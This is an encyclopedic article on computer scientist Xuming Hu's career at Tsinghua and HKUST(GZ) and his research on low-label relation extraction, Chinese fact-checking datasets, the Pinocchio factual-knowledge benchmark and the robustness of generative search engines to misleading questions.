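# Xuming Hu: career and research from Tsinghua University to HKUST (Guangzhou)

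## Training, appointment and honors

Xuming Hu (胡旭明) is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with human language. He earned his doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is an assistant professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), or HKUST(GZ). His early research was on extracting structured facts from text. He then worked on checking claims against evidence, and since about 2023 he has mostly studied how far large language models can be trusted. As of January 2026, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Xuming Hu*, listed ten journal articles and 69 conference papers, not counting preprints. He is the first author of 21 of these 79.

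A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets large models write, translate and answer questions. Relation extraction, an older and narrower task, is finding how two things named in a text are related. Given a sentence about Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw, a relation extraction system should return both names and the relation "place of birth". If a language model answers a question about Curie's origins by saying fluently that she was born in Paris, that is a hallucination, output that reads well but contradicts the facts or the input. Researchers measure how often models hallucinate with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. Much of Hu's work deals with small factual statements, such as that Curie was born in Warsaw. He first wanted to extract them from text with little human labelling,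 and later to find out whether models get them right.

### Doctorate and the visit to Hong Kong

Hu did his doctoral work at Tsinghua's School of Software. Neither his personal homepage, *Xuming Hu*, nor his HKUST(GZ) faculty profile, *HU Xuming 胡旭明*, lists an earlier degree or the years of the doctorate.

Hu probably started his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2019 and finished around the end of 2023 or the start of 2024. He introduced himself as a fourth-year doctoral student on an undated page of the laboratory he visited in Hong Kong, CUHK MISC Lab's *Xuming Hu*, and that visit ended in August 2023. His first paper also fits a 2019 start: he and his co-authors posted SelfORE, a method for extracting relations without a fixed list of relation types, in April 2020. In January 2024 Hu announced that he was an "Outstanding Graduate of Beijing", and two months later his new university was advertising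 a talk by "Dr. Xuming HU".

Hu was a visiting scholar under Irwin King at the Machine Intelligence and Social Computing (MISC) Lab at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). On his homepage, Hu dates the visit from May 2022 to August 2023, but on the lab's page, also in the first person, he writes that it began in September 2022. *Xuming Hu*, a speaker profile on Underline, a site that hosts recorded conference talks, has the same dates as the homepage, but the wording is so similar that it hardly counts as independent evidence. His publications don't settle the matter, since his first preprint with King as a co-author dates from November 2022, which is compatible with either starting month.

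On the lab page, Hu described his interests at the time as information extraction with few labels or in open-ended settings, and automated fact-checking that retrieves real-world evidence. His homepage, whose latest dated entry is from March 2024, instead lists hallucination, trustworthy language models, multimodal language models (those that also take in images, video or sound) and applications in science.

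### Who supervised him

Hu names Philip S. Yu as his adviser and Lijie Wen as his co-adviser on both his homepage and the MISC Lab page. The notice for his March 2024 talk, Hu (2024), *Analysis and Research on Trustworthy LLMs*, lists only Yu. This doesn't contradict the other pages, since the notice's biography of Hu is only a few lines long and may have left Wen out to save space.

How the two divided the work is less clear, partly because Yu's main post was in another country. He is a Distinguished Professor at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), where he holds the Wexler Chair in Information Technology, and is best known for data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data. According to UIC's *Philip S. Yu*, he previously managed a department at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center and is a Fellow of the ACM and the IEEE, large professional societies in computing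 and electrical engineering. His second appointment was at Tsinghua University, where he headed the Institute for Data Science from December 2014, according to a résumé on the School of Software's site, *俞士纶教授（Philip S. Yu）简历*.

Wen has been at Tsinghua since starting as an undergraduate in 1996. According to his Tsinghua University faculty page, *Lijie WEN*, he joined the School of Software as an assistant professor in 2009 and became an associate professor in December 2012. He works on natural language processing, large-scale data processing and business process analysis.

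King, the host in Hong Kong, directs the MISC Lab and works on areas including machine learning, social computing and trustworthy AI, according to CUHK's *Irwin King*. He chaired CUHK's computer science and engineering department from 2020 to 2023. He has been the university's pro-vice-chancellor for education since 2025, according to CUHK's *Prof. Irwin King Kuo-chin*.

Author lists give a rough picture of who was involved in what. Between 2020 and 2023 Hu appeared on 28 conference papers in dblp, and the three senior researchers are spread over them like this:

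| Conference papers, 2020–2023 | Total | With Yu | With Wen | With King |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu is first author | 15 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Someone else is first author | 13 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

(The second row includes one paper, HiURE, for which Hu reports an equal contribution with its first author, Shuliang Liu.)

Yu is the last author on every paper that Hu led, except a one-page piece that Hu published alone. In this field, the last place usually belongs to the senior supervisor. Wen is on most of those papers too, and on ten of the thirteen that other people led. Yu is on only four of those thirteen. This pattern would fit Yu supervising Hu's thesis work from a distance while Wen ran the group in Beijing in which Hu collaborated with others. That is only a guess from author lists, which don't record who proposed an idea or who met Hu every week.

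There is some evidence that Yu's involvement was more than nominal, since one of Yu's collaborators took part in Hu's work from the start. Chenwei Zhang, who had been publishing with Yu since at least 2016 according to UIC's publication list, co-authored the first three conference papers that Hu led, all on relation extraction. King's involvement is easier to place, because Hu's three papers with King all date from 2023 and list Yu, but not Wen, as a co-author.

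### The post in Guangzhou

Hu most likely joined HKUST(GZ) as an assistant professor between August 2023 and March 2024. His university profile gives no appointment date, but he was a visiting student in Hong Kong until August 2023. On 20 March 2024 he wrote on his homepage that he had no places left for doctoral students starting that autumn, and the notice for his talk on 29 March lists him as an assistant professor.

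His unit is the Artificial Intelligence Thrust. HKUST(GZ) opened in 2022 with "hubs" and "thrusts" instead of schools and departments, a structure meant to encourage work across disciplines, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong university fosters interdisciplinary education model* (2026). A thrust is roughly a department with a research theme, and it belongs to a larger hub. In a guide for applicants, *The second batch of Mphil applications for HKUST (GZ) is now OPEN!!!* (2024), the blogger abinzzz counts four hubs and 17 thrusts, and puts artificial intelligence in the Information Hub with data science, computational media and the Internet of Things.

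Hu's interests fit this thrust well. HKUST(GZ)'s *About AI* lists natural language processing, multimodal models and trustworthy AI among the research areas. In it, Xiaowen Chu, the acting head, also names trust and transparency among the increasingly urgent questions. Chu and Hu have written several papers together since 2024, including a benchmark, led by Xiang Liu, for long generated texts.

In its profile of Hu, HKUST(GZ) calls him an associate researcher (副研究员), an assistant professor and a doctoral supervisor. The most likely explanation is that assistant professors there also hold a rank on the mainland Chinese scale for researchers, so "associate researcher" is probably neither a promotion nor a separate research job. China Daily's *Liang Junwei* (2025) gives the same three titles to another member of the thrust, who finished his doctorate in 2021, although two people are limited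 evidence.

He also has a tie to the older HKUST campus at Clear Water Bay in Hong Kong. This doesn't come automatically with a job in Guangzhou, because HKUST(GZ) is a legally separate institution. Hu wrote on his homepage that he "will also be affiliated" with the Department of Computer Science and Engineering at Clear Water Bay, and dblp lists both universities as his affiliations. Hao Liu, an assistant professor in the same thrust, has a similar arrangement. HKUST(GZ) describes him as an affiliated assistant professor in the Clear Water Bay department.

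There is no sign that Hu changed his title or employer in 2025 or 2026, though the evidence is stronger for his employer. In January 2026 dblp still listed the same two affiliations, but it doesn't record academic ranks. The profile that gives his rank is undated, so a recent promotion could easily be missing.

### Honors and service

HKUST(GZ) lists three honors, all of them from Hu's time as a student:

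- Outstanding Graduate of Beijing, a distinction for students finishing at the city's universities, which Hu announced in January 2024.
- The National Scholarship, a Chinese state award for students with strong records. The profile has no year for it.
- A travel award from SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval. This has no year either, but 2023 is a reasonable guess, because all five of the SIGIR papers that Hu led appeared that year.

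Hu's own news list stops in January 2024, so it does not show whether he has won prizes or grants as a faculty member.

The university also credits him with more than 20 first-author papers in leading journals and conferences over five years, a figure that already appeared in the notice for his March 2024 talk. The figure looks slightly high for that date. Hu had about 18 first-author journal and conference papers in dblp by then, including those accepted but not yet published, and the count passed 20 only in 2025. Counting HiURE would narrow the gap, and dblp may have missed a paper or two. Both biographies also name KDD, a major data mining conference, among the venues for these papers, but the only KDD paper in his dblp entry lists Aiwei Liu first and Hu second.

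Hu moved quickly from reviewing papers to organizing reviews. He served on the program committees of EMNLP, one of the main conferences in natural language processing, from 2021 to 2023, and of ACL, the field's leading conference, in 2022. He has also reviewed for AAAI, SIGIR, the Web Conference and three IEEE journals.

In September 2023, probably before he had his doctorate, Hu became an action editor for ACL Rolling Review, the shared system through which ACL and its sister conferences review submissions. An action editor oversees a paper's reviewers and writes a recommendation based on their reports. Hu then announced that he would be an area chair, a role with much the same duties at a particular conference, for three meetings in 2024. He announced the EACL role in October, the NAACL role in December and the ACL role in January. EACL and NAACL are the European and North American counterparts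 of ACL.

As a doctoral student, Hu also helped run two public contests, the Chongqing Artificial Intelligence Competition in 2022 and the International Big Data Competition in 2023. HKUST(GZ) credits him with organizing both but does not describe his role. It reports more than 3,000 teams, apparently for the two contests combined.

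## Extracting relations from text with few labels

Hu's doctoral work, supervised by Yu and Wen, started from the expense of labelling the sentences that relation extraction systems learn from. Someone has to read each sentence and pick the right relation from a list. TACRED, a dataset that many researchers use for testing, has about 75,000 training sentences and 42 relation types, including "no relation". A new subject area usually needs a new list and new labels, while unlabelled text costs almost nothing.

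One shortcut is self-training, in which a model learns from a few sentences labeled by people and then labels many more for its own further training. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels.

### Why self-training goes wrong

Suppose people correctly label 100 sentences, and a model trained on them labels 900 more with 80% accuracy. Of the 1,000 sentences in the combined set, 180 (18%) have wrong labels. When the model trains again, nothing marks those 180 as different from the rest.

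A model's mistakes usually follow a pattern, so they cancel out less than random errors would. Say that 120 of the 180 errors are sentences about where somebody lived, which the model labelled "place of birth". The next model is trained on these 120 examples and learns the confusion as a rule. If its accuracy on the next 900 sentences slips to 78%, it adds 198 wrong labels, and the set of 1,900 sentences now has 378, or almost 20%. Even at a steady 80%, the share would rise to about 19%, because the 100 human labels make up a smaller part of the set. This decline is called gradual drift, and most of Hu's early papers are attempts to prevent it.

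### SelfORE

*SelfORE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses no human labels and has to find the relation types itself, a task called open relation extraction. It works as a loop of three parts. Hu was the first author of the paper, which appeared at EMNLP 2020.

In the first step of the loop, encoding, SelfORE puts markers around the two names in a sentence, such as "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw", and passes the sentence through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word or marker into 768 numbers that depend on the surrounding words. SelfORE keeps the numbers for the markers in front of the two names and joins them into one vector of 1,536 numbers. Ideally, sentences that express the same relation end up with similar vectors even if their wording differs.

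Next comes adaptive clustering. A small network compresses each vector to 200 numbers, and k-means, a standard method for grouping nearby points, supplies starting centres for the clusters. SelfORE then computes the probability that sentence $n$ belongs to cluster $k$:

$$q_{nk} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert z_n-\mu_k\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k'}\left(1+\lVert z_n-\mu_{k'}\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

Here $z_n$ is the compressed vector and $\mu_k$ is the centre of the cluster, so clusters with nearer centres get higher probabilities. SelfORE squares these probabilities, divides each by the size of its cluster to keep large clusters from dominating, and rescales them to add up to 1. For a sentence with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two equally large clusters, the results are about 0.84 and 0.16. SelfORE trains the small network with these results as targets, which makes confident assignments more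 confident.

Each sentence's most probable cluster then becomes its pseudo-label, and a classifier learns to predict that label from the sentence. Training the classifier also adjusts BERT, so the next round of clustering uses better vectors. The loop stops once fewer than 10% of the pseudo-labels change between rounds. SelfORE labels each cluster with the phrase that appears most often between the two entity names in its sentences, for example "capital city" for the relation "capital".

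Hu and colleagues tested SelfORE on three datasets. NYT+FB matches *New York Times* sentences with facts from the Freebase database, and the two T-REx datasets match Wikipedia sentences with facts from Wikidata. Sentences in T-REx SPO always contain a phrase for the relation, while those in T-REx DS may not. The best baseline overall was UIE-BERT, a 2019 method by Étienne Simon and colleagues that Hu's team had upgraded with BERT.

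| Dataset | Labelled sentences | Relations | B³ F1 | V-measure F1 | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT+FB | 41,000 | 262 | 41.5 → 49.1 | 39.9 → 46.6 | 35.1 → 40.3 |
| T-REx SPO | 763,000 | 615 | 38.1 → 41.0 | 39.1 → 41.4 | 23.5 → 33.7 |
| T-REx DS | nearly 12 million | 1,189 | 22.4 → 32.9 | 31.2 → 32.4 | 12.3 → 20.1 |

(The first score in each cell is for UIE-BERT and the second for SelfORE. A perfect score is 100.)

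All three measures compare the clusters with the true relations. For each sentence, B³ calculates how much of the sentence's cluster shares its relation, and how many of the sentences with that relation are in the cluster. V-measure uses entropy to calculate much the same thing for whole clusters. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the two groupings match on whether a pair of sentences belongs together, corrected for chance.

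These scores look low partly because every system followed earlier work in sorting hundreds of relations into only ten clusters. Ten clusters can still capture much of the data, since a few relations cover most of the sentences.

On NYT+FB, most of SelfORE's advantage came from the loop. Removing the classifier, so that BERT was not updated, lowered the B³ score from 49.1 to 30.7. Replacing adaptive clustering with plain k-means lowered it only to 46.2.

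### Two answers to gradual drift

Hu was the first author of two papers published in 2021 on an easier version of the problem, where the list of relations is fixed and people have labelled a small share of the sentences.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed MetaSRE in *Semi-supervised Relation Extraction via Incremental Meta Self-Training*. It has two networks of the same design. The classifier learns from both human labels and pseudo-labels, while the labelling network produces the pseudo-labels but never trains on them. After the classifier takes a training step, MetaSRE measures its error on the human-labelled sentences and adjusts the labelling network to reduce that error, so the labelling network learns to judge which pseudo-labels help.

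MetaSRE also drops the 10% of pseudo-labels with the lowest confidence and weights the others by confidence. With 10% of the labels in SemEval, a smaller collection with 19 relation types, its F1 score was 80.09, a measure that combines the share of extracted relations that are correct with the share of true relations found. Keeping every pseudo-label lowered the score to 77.28, and keeping only 60% lowered it to 74.89, probably because rarer relations then lost too many examples.

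GradLRE has no second network. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable number in the model, and shows how to change them to reduce the error on some piece of data. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Imitation Reinforcement Learning for Low Resource Relation Extraction*, assumed that a correct pseudo-label would push the model in roughly the same direction as the human labels do. They turned this into a reward:

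$$R = \frac{g_l \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_l\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

Here $g_l$ is the average gradient on the labelled data and $g_p$ is the gradient on a sentence with its pseudo-label. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a model with only two adjustable numbers, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give a reward of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0.

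GradLRE multiplies each sentence's training loss by its reward, so a pseudo-label with a reward near zero hardly affects the model. If the reward is above 0.5, meaning the angle between the sentence's gradient and the average gradient $g_l$ is less than 60 degrees, the sentence joins the labelled data and its gradient is included in $g_l$. A wrong label that passes this threshold therefore affects how later labels are judged, so GradLRE can slow gradual drift but doesn't rule it out.

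Both papers used SemEval and TACRED, with half of each training set as unlabelled text. The table has F1 scores for the smallest and largest shares of human labels:

| Method | SemEval, 5% | SemEval, 30% | TACRED, 3% | TACRED, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, human labels only | 72.71 | 80.55 | 41.11 | 56.55 |
| Plain self-training | 71.34 | 81.71 | 42.11 | 56.52 |
| MetaSRE | 78.33 | 84.81 | 46.16 | 58.94 |
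| GradLRE | 79.65 | 85.52 | 47.37 | 59.93 |
| BERT, correct labels for the unlabelled half too | 83.64 | 87.08 | 62.93 | 64.69 |

(The two BERT rows are from the MetaSRE paper.)

On average, MetaSRE beat the previous best method by 2.18 points on SemEval and 1.54 on TACRED. GradLRE then beat MetaSRE by 1.21 and 1.15 points. These gains are small, but GradLRE scored higher in all six settings.

GradLRE closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two BERT rows with 5% of the SemEval labels, but less than a third with 3% of the TACRED labels. TACRED is harder because nearly four-fifths of its sentences express none of the listed relations. A 3% sample has only about 480 sentences that express one, spread over 41 relation types.

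The table is weaker evidence that plain self-training makes results worse. With 5% labeled data on SemEval, it scored 1.4 points below BERT trained only on human labels, but both scores varied by more than a point between runs. The GradLRE paper also gives two scores for that baseline, 70.71 in its main comparison and 72.71 in a later one, and plain self-training beats the lower score.

GradLRE can also work without unlabelled text by masking parts of labelled sentences and filling the gaps with BERT. "A letter was delivered to my office" might become "A letter was sent from my office", which needs a new label. With 10% of the SemEval labels, this worked almost as well as using real unlabelled text (81.47 against 81.69). With 3% of the TACRED labels, it was clearly worse (43.34 against 47.37).

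### HiURE and the web version of SelfORE

SelfORE can also drift gradually, because it trains BERT on cluster labels that nobody has checked. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) made this criticism in *HiURE* and removed the classifier. HiURE picks typical sentences, called exemplars, to represent groups at three levels, from broad to narrow. Training pulls each sentence's vector towards the exemplars of its own groups and away from the others. This also reduces a problem with contrastive learning, a common technique that pushes every sentence away from every other one, even when both express the same relation, such as a birth. HiURE still does some of this. Zhang and Chen (2023) argued in *Siamese Representation Learning for Unsupervised Relation Extraction* that such false contrasts damage the hierarchy of relations, and trained only on pairs that should be similar. HiURE reached a B³ score of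 45.3 on NYT+FB and 56.7 on TACRED, compared with 41.4 and 47.6 for SelfORE.

SelfORE processes only one sentence at a time, and a sentence like "Curie often wrote to Warsaw" gives little information about how the two are related. *Reading Broadly to Open Your Mind* (Hu, Hong et al., 2024) adds context to SelfORE's self-supervised approach by using documents found through web search. Hu was the first of its eight authors, and it appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*. The extra documents should help most when the sentence is vague, but a document about Curie and Warsaw may describe a different relation from the one in the sentence.

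### Problems with the tests

I'd put limited weight on the NYT+FB scores because many of the labels are wrong and the test sentences are also part of the training data. If Freebase lists Warsaw as Curie's birthplace, the dataset can apply the birthplace label to a sentence about her visiting the city. Tran, Le and Ananiadou (2020), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Relation Extraction*, found wrong labels on 35 of 100 randomly chosen sentences, and the HiURE team later found more than 40 in its own sample of 100.

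Tran and colleagues also showed that a system could beat the best earlier methods on B³ using only the types of the two names in a sentence, such as a person and a place. SelfORE was not in that comparison, but Liu and colleagues later reran both systems. On NYT+FB, SelfORE scored 41.4, well below the 49.1 in its own paper, and the entity-type method scored 41.9. On TACRED, the entity-type method led by 49.3 to 47.6. Both gaps between the two systems are within the variation between runs, but the results give little evidence that SelfORE's loop learned much beyond the types of the names. The evidence that HiURE did is stronger, at least on TACRED, where it led the entity-type method by more than seven points.

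Another objection is that open relation extraction methods typically assume that all the relations in the unlabelled text are new, or that someone has already separated the new ones from the known ones. In *Towards a More Generalized Approach in Open Relation Extraction*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who are at Iowa State University and were not working with Hu, pointed out that real text mixes the two. Their system, MixORE, looks for sentences that fit none of the known relations, groups them, and trains on the clearest members of each group along with the human-labelled data.

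In their tests, each dataset had six new relations mixed in with more than 30 known ones. On FewRel, a collection based on Wikipedia, an adapted HiURE came close to MixORE on the new relations, with a B³ score of 88.4 against 89.7. On the known relations, its F1 score was only 43.5, against 83.3. The test is harsh on HiURE, which was never designed to recognize known relations, but anyone processing real text would need to handle both kinds. Users have to specify the number of new relations for MixORE in advance, and on TACRED its first pass found only three of the six.

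*On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024), led by Shiao Meng with Hu as second author, tested whether models that extract relations from whole documents still work when the names change. The team replaced the names in two standard datasets with other names from Wikidata and left the rest of the text alone. The text still supported the same answers, but three specialized models and two large language models all made more mistakes. The problem was worst for relations that span several sentences and for documents with many names. The models had probably learned, in part, which names go with which relations. The team also proposed a training method that made the specialized models more robust.

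### What large language models changed

The scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because they come from systems built on BERT or older encoders. A large language model can extract relations from a written instruction, without a training set for the task, which removes much of the original reason for pseudo-labels. By 2025, Hu had largely moved from extracting facts to checking them.

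Small models may still be worth using where a task is narrow and the volume of text is large. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), on which Hu was last and corresponding author, compared small BERT-like models with large language models on six difficult text classification datasets. BERT-like models trained for the task often beat the large models, whether the large models answered directly or the researchers built classifiers on their internal states. The small models did best where surface patterns were enough to classify the text, and the large ones did best where a task needed deeper understanding or knowledge of the world. Relation extraction probably requires some surface pattern matching and some deeper understanding.

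That comparison is from May 2025, and newer large models would probably do better. Training the large model for the task can also help. *Advancing Single and Multi-task Text Classification through Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that a fully trained Llama3-70B beat RoBERTa-large, a BERT-like model roughly 200 times smaller. This is compatible with the result from Hu's group, which used the large model's direct answers and internal states without training the model itself.

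In at least one test of open relation extraction, a larger model brought a modest gain. *ReaORE* (2026) describes a system built on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model about 70 times the size of the BERT model in MixORE. On FewRel, in MixORE's mixed setting, the system raised the F1 score on known relations from 83.3 to 86.0 and the B³ score on new ones from 89.7 to 90.1. An 8-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of 2026, so this result is weak evidence of what the best models could do.

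## Checking claims and testing what language models know

If a text wrongly states that Marie Curie was born in Paris, a relation extraction system should still return Paris as her birthplace. Checking whether the text is right requires other documents. Hu began working on this kind of fact-checking in 2022, mostly with Zhijiang Guo (郭志江), who was then at the University of Cambridge.

Guo knew the field better than Hu did. After a doctorate at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, he was a postdoctoral researcher from 2020 to 2022 with Andreas Vlachos, who had helped define automated fact-checking as a research task in 2014. He then became a senior researcher at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. By March 2024 he had co-organized four workshops on fact extraction and verification, according to the notice for his talk *Towards Better Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Guo, 2024). He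 and Hu now both work at HKUST(GZ), which Guo joined as an assistant professor in spring 2025, according to his *Prospective Students and Visitors*.

Hu lists six papers with Guo from 2022 to 2024 on his homepage, and they also wrote a seventh, a study of search engines. Hu is the first author of all seven. Five deal with claims or factual knowledge, while the other two are still about extracting or editing structured information, so the change of subject was gradual. Guo was second author on the first paper and last author, the senior position, on the final two.

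### CHEF

Evidence-based fact-checking uses retrieved documents to judge whether a claim is true, false or undecided. A system that uses only a claim's wording cannot detect a well-written falsehood. Most datasets for the task were in English, and many used artificial claims that annotators had made by altering Wikipedia sentences. *CHEF* (Hu, Guo et al., 2022) introduced the first Chinese dataset for the task, with 10,000 real claims. Hu and Guo contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at NAACL.

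The team took 7,311 claims from four fact-checking sites, including Piyao in mainland China and TFC in Taiwan. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so the team took the other 2,689 from a news site. Chinese fact-checking articles often don't state the claim or the verdict explicitly, so annotators had to read each article and write both down. They also added missing dates and places, since a claim that pork prices had risen sharply because of swine fever was true in 2020 but false in 2021.

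The team collected evidence by entering each claim into Google and keeping the ten highest-ranked results, excluding known sources of misinformation and fact-checking sites, which would give away the answer. Annotators then picked up to five relevant sentences. One claim was that 120,800 students took Chengdu's high school entrance exam in 2019 but that schools had only 43,000 places. Both numbers appear in the retrieved document, but the first covers the whole city and the second only its central districts, so the verdict is "refuted".

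Most earlier systems split the work between a program that ranked sentences and another that judged the claim. A wrong verdict taught the first program nothing. Hu and colleagues instead treated the choice of evidence as a hidden variable, a quantity that the model has to infer because nobody supplies it during training. Each sentence $i$ gets a switch $k_i$ between 0 (ignore) and 1 (use), and the system multiplies the sentence's vector $h_i$ by it before judging the claim $c$. Training maximizes

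$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y \mid k_1h_1,\ldots,k_nh_n,\,c)\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct verdict and the average runs over random settings of the switches.

This kind of training needs small changes in the network to cause small changes in the result, so simple on/off switches would block it. The system instead draws each $k_i$ from a continuous distribution that extends slightly beyond 0 and 1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A draw of −0.05 becomes 0, for example, and the sentence is dropped. Because the draws depend smoothly on the network, training can still use errors in the verdict to adjust the probability that a sentence is used.

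| Evidence | BERT classifier | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | – |
| Google's search summaries | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Sentences most similar in meaning to the claim | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| Sentences chosen by the hidden-variable system | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Sentences chosen by annotators | 79.0 | 79.8 |

(The scores are micro F1, which here equals the percentage of correct verdicts. The graph classifier models connections between the evidence sentences.)

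Finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty, since even the best system gained almost 11 points when it was given the annotators' sentences. The remaining errors are harder to interpret because a second group of annotators, judging 310 claims from the selected evidence alone, matched the official label 88.7% of the time. The realistic ceiling is therefore probably closer to 89 than 100.

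The first row shows a weakness in the dataset, since a claim's wording alone helps predict its verdict. A classifier that saw only the claim scored 54.5, while guessing would score about 33 because the test set has equal numbers of the three verdicts. The annotators removed one clue by turning rhetorical questions, which Chinese fact-checkers often use for false claims, into statements. The mix of sources may have left others, if claims from the news site tend to be true and are also worded differently.

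### ReRead and MR2

Good evidence should persuade a reader and be what the system actually relied on. In *Read it Twice*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained a system called ReRead to choose evidence that meets both requirements. It learns to pick the sentences that CHEF's annotators picked, so that the evidence convinces people. The chosen sentences should also be enough to reach the verdict on their own, and the verdict should get worse without them, so that the evidence is faithful to the system's own decision. The part that judges claims then trains again on the improved evidence.

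ReRead beat the older hidden-variable system by 4.3 points on average, but ReRead was trained on annotators' choices and the older system wasn't. Without those annotations, ReRead's lead with BERT on the test set shrinks from 4.1 points to 0.9, which is within the variation between runs. The annotations can't explain all of ReRead's performance, though, since another method trained on them scored only 65.0, against 70.9 for the full ReRead.

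*MR2* (2023), with Hu as first author and Guo as second, extended the approach to rumors that combine text and images. A genuine photograph of an old flood can mislead if somebody posts it as today's news, even if neither the picture nor the caption looks suspicious alone. The dataset has English posts from Twitter and Chinese posts from Weibo, each labelled as a rumor, not a rumor or unconfirmed. It also includes web pages that the team found by searching for the text, and the results of reverse image searches, which can show where a picture appeared before. *Multimodal rumor detection enhanced by external evidence and forgery features* (2026) reports experiments on both its English and Chinese posts.

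### Pinocchio

Large language models often answer factual questions without looking anything up. *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Pinocchio, a benchmark for testing how much they know. Most of its 20,713 questions started as claims in existing fact-checking datasets, including CHEF. Students rewrote the claims as questions with three possible answers: "Yes", "No" and "Not Sure Enough". The paper received a spotlight distinction at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Hu shared first authorship with Junzhe Chen and Xiaochuan Li.

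One sample question is whether gas prices had risen 99 percent since Obama became president, the highest increase since Carter. The expected answer is "No". The model gets no documents, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

The team tested eleven models, from small open ones such as LLaMA-7B to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did best overall with 47.0% correct. GPT-4 was not among them. The table breaks the questions down by task and compares GPT-3.5-Turbo with a system that gives the same answer every time:

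| Task | What it tests | Questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifaceted | Combining several facts | 3,332 | 53.6 | 33.3 |
| Structural | Facts from tables as well as text | 3,944 | 44.8 | 49.5 |
| Adversarial | Resisting misleading claims | 1,736 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| Temporal | Facts that change over time | 3,296 | 37.4 | 57.6 |
| Real-world | Claims that spread online | 3,582 | 50.4 | 55.5 |
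| Domain-specific | Health and science | 2,608 | 38.7 | 44.3 |
| Multilingual | Claims in 27 languages | 2,215 | 41.3 | 38.3 |

(Both score columns are percentages of correct answers. The last one follows from the numbers of each answer in the benchmark.)

GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall accuracy of 47.0% was a poor result, since always answering "No" would get 41.4% right. On four of the seven tasks, the model would have scored higher by repeating one answer. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because repeating one answer takes no knowledge, whereas the model's F1 score of 44.8 reflects some ability to tell the three answers apart.

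The team tested four prompts: the plain question, the question with a request to think step by step, the question preceded by three solved examples, and the question preceded by three examples with written-out reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy stayed between 46.8% and 47.2% across all four, but Vicuna-7B, a small open model, rose from 33.2% with the plain question to 48.5% with examples and reasoning. On a subset of 1,400 questions, taking a majority vote over several answers raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.1%, and letting the model revise its answer after feedback raised it to 46.0%.

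On the multifaceted task, GPT-3.5-Turbo's F1 score fell from 51.3 for questions that relied on one fact to 45.2 for those that needed the most steps. The model also did worse when the relevant facts came from tables (34.8) than from ordinary sentences (40.0).

### What fixed answers can show

A low score on Pinocchio doesn't always mean a model lacks the fact. In the original datasets, the third label meant that the documents supplied with a claim didn't settle it. Pinocchio keeps this label, which applies to about 17% of its questions, but removes the documents. A model that learned the answer elsewhere and correctly answers "Yes" can therefore be marked wrong. The temporal task has a similar problem because it draws on successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Whether a claim about a changing number is true depends on the version, which the model isn't given. The gas price question is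 also easier to answer for someone who knows when the claim was made.

The labels also contain ordinary errors. Two of the paper's authors checked 210 questions and agreed with the label for 92.4% of them. The labels are accurate enough to compare models that score between 20% and 50%, but the errors would obscure differences among models that score above 90%.

Correct answers can overstate a model's knowledge, because with three options it can guess or pick up on wording, as the claim-only classifier did on CHEF. A fixed answer key allows easy, repeatable comparisons on thousands of questions, and a model that does badly on many kinds of question is unlikely to be reliable. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it and failed to retrieve it.

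In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish what a model has stored from what it knows. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model might correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

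GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. These numbers aren't comparable with Pinocchio's, since one wrong answer out of four is enough for a fact to count as unknown, and the facts were chosen not to change over time. They still suggest that the 2023 scores are out of date. When a model today gets a well-documented fact wrong, it is more likely that it failed to recall the fact than that it never learned it.

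### When search makes answers worse

In *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that letting a language model search the web, which should reduce its factual errors, could increase them. A generative search engine retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with citations. The team gave 534 sentences designed to mislead to three of these engines (Bing Chat, Perplexity and YouChat) and to three models without search. Five people judged the answers, and their judgments agreed closely.

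The search engines gave wrong answers to 31.6% of the sentences, compared with 24.4% for the models without search. These rates exclude sentences where the system had already got the original, unaltered fact wrong. On average, the engines did worse in six of the seven groups of sentences and better in one.

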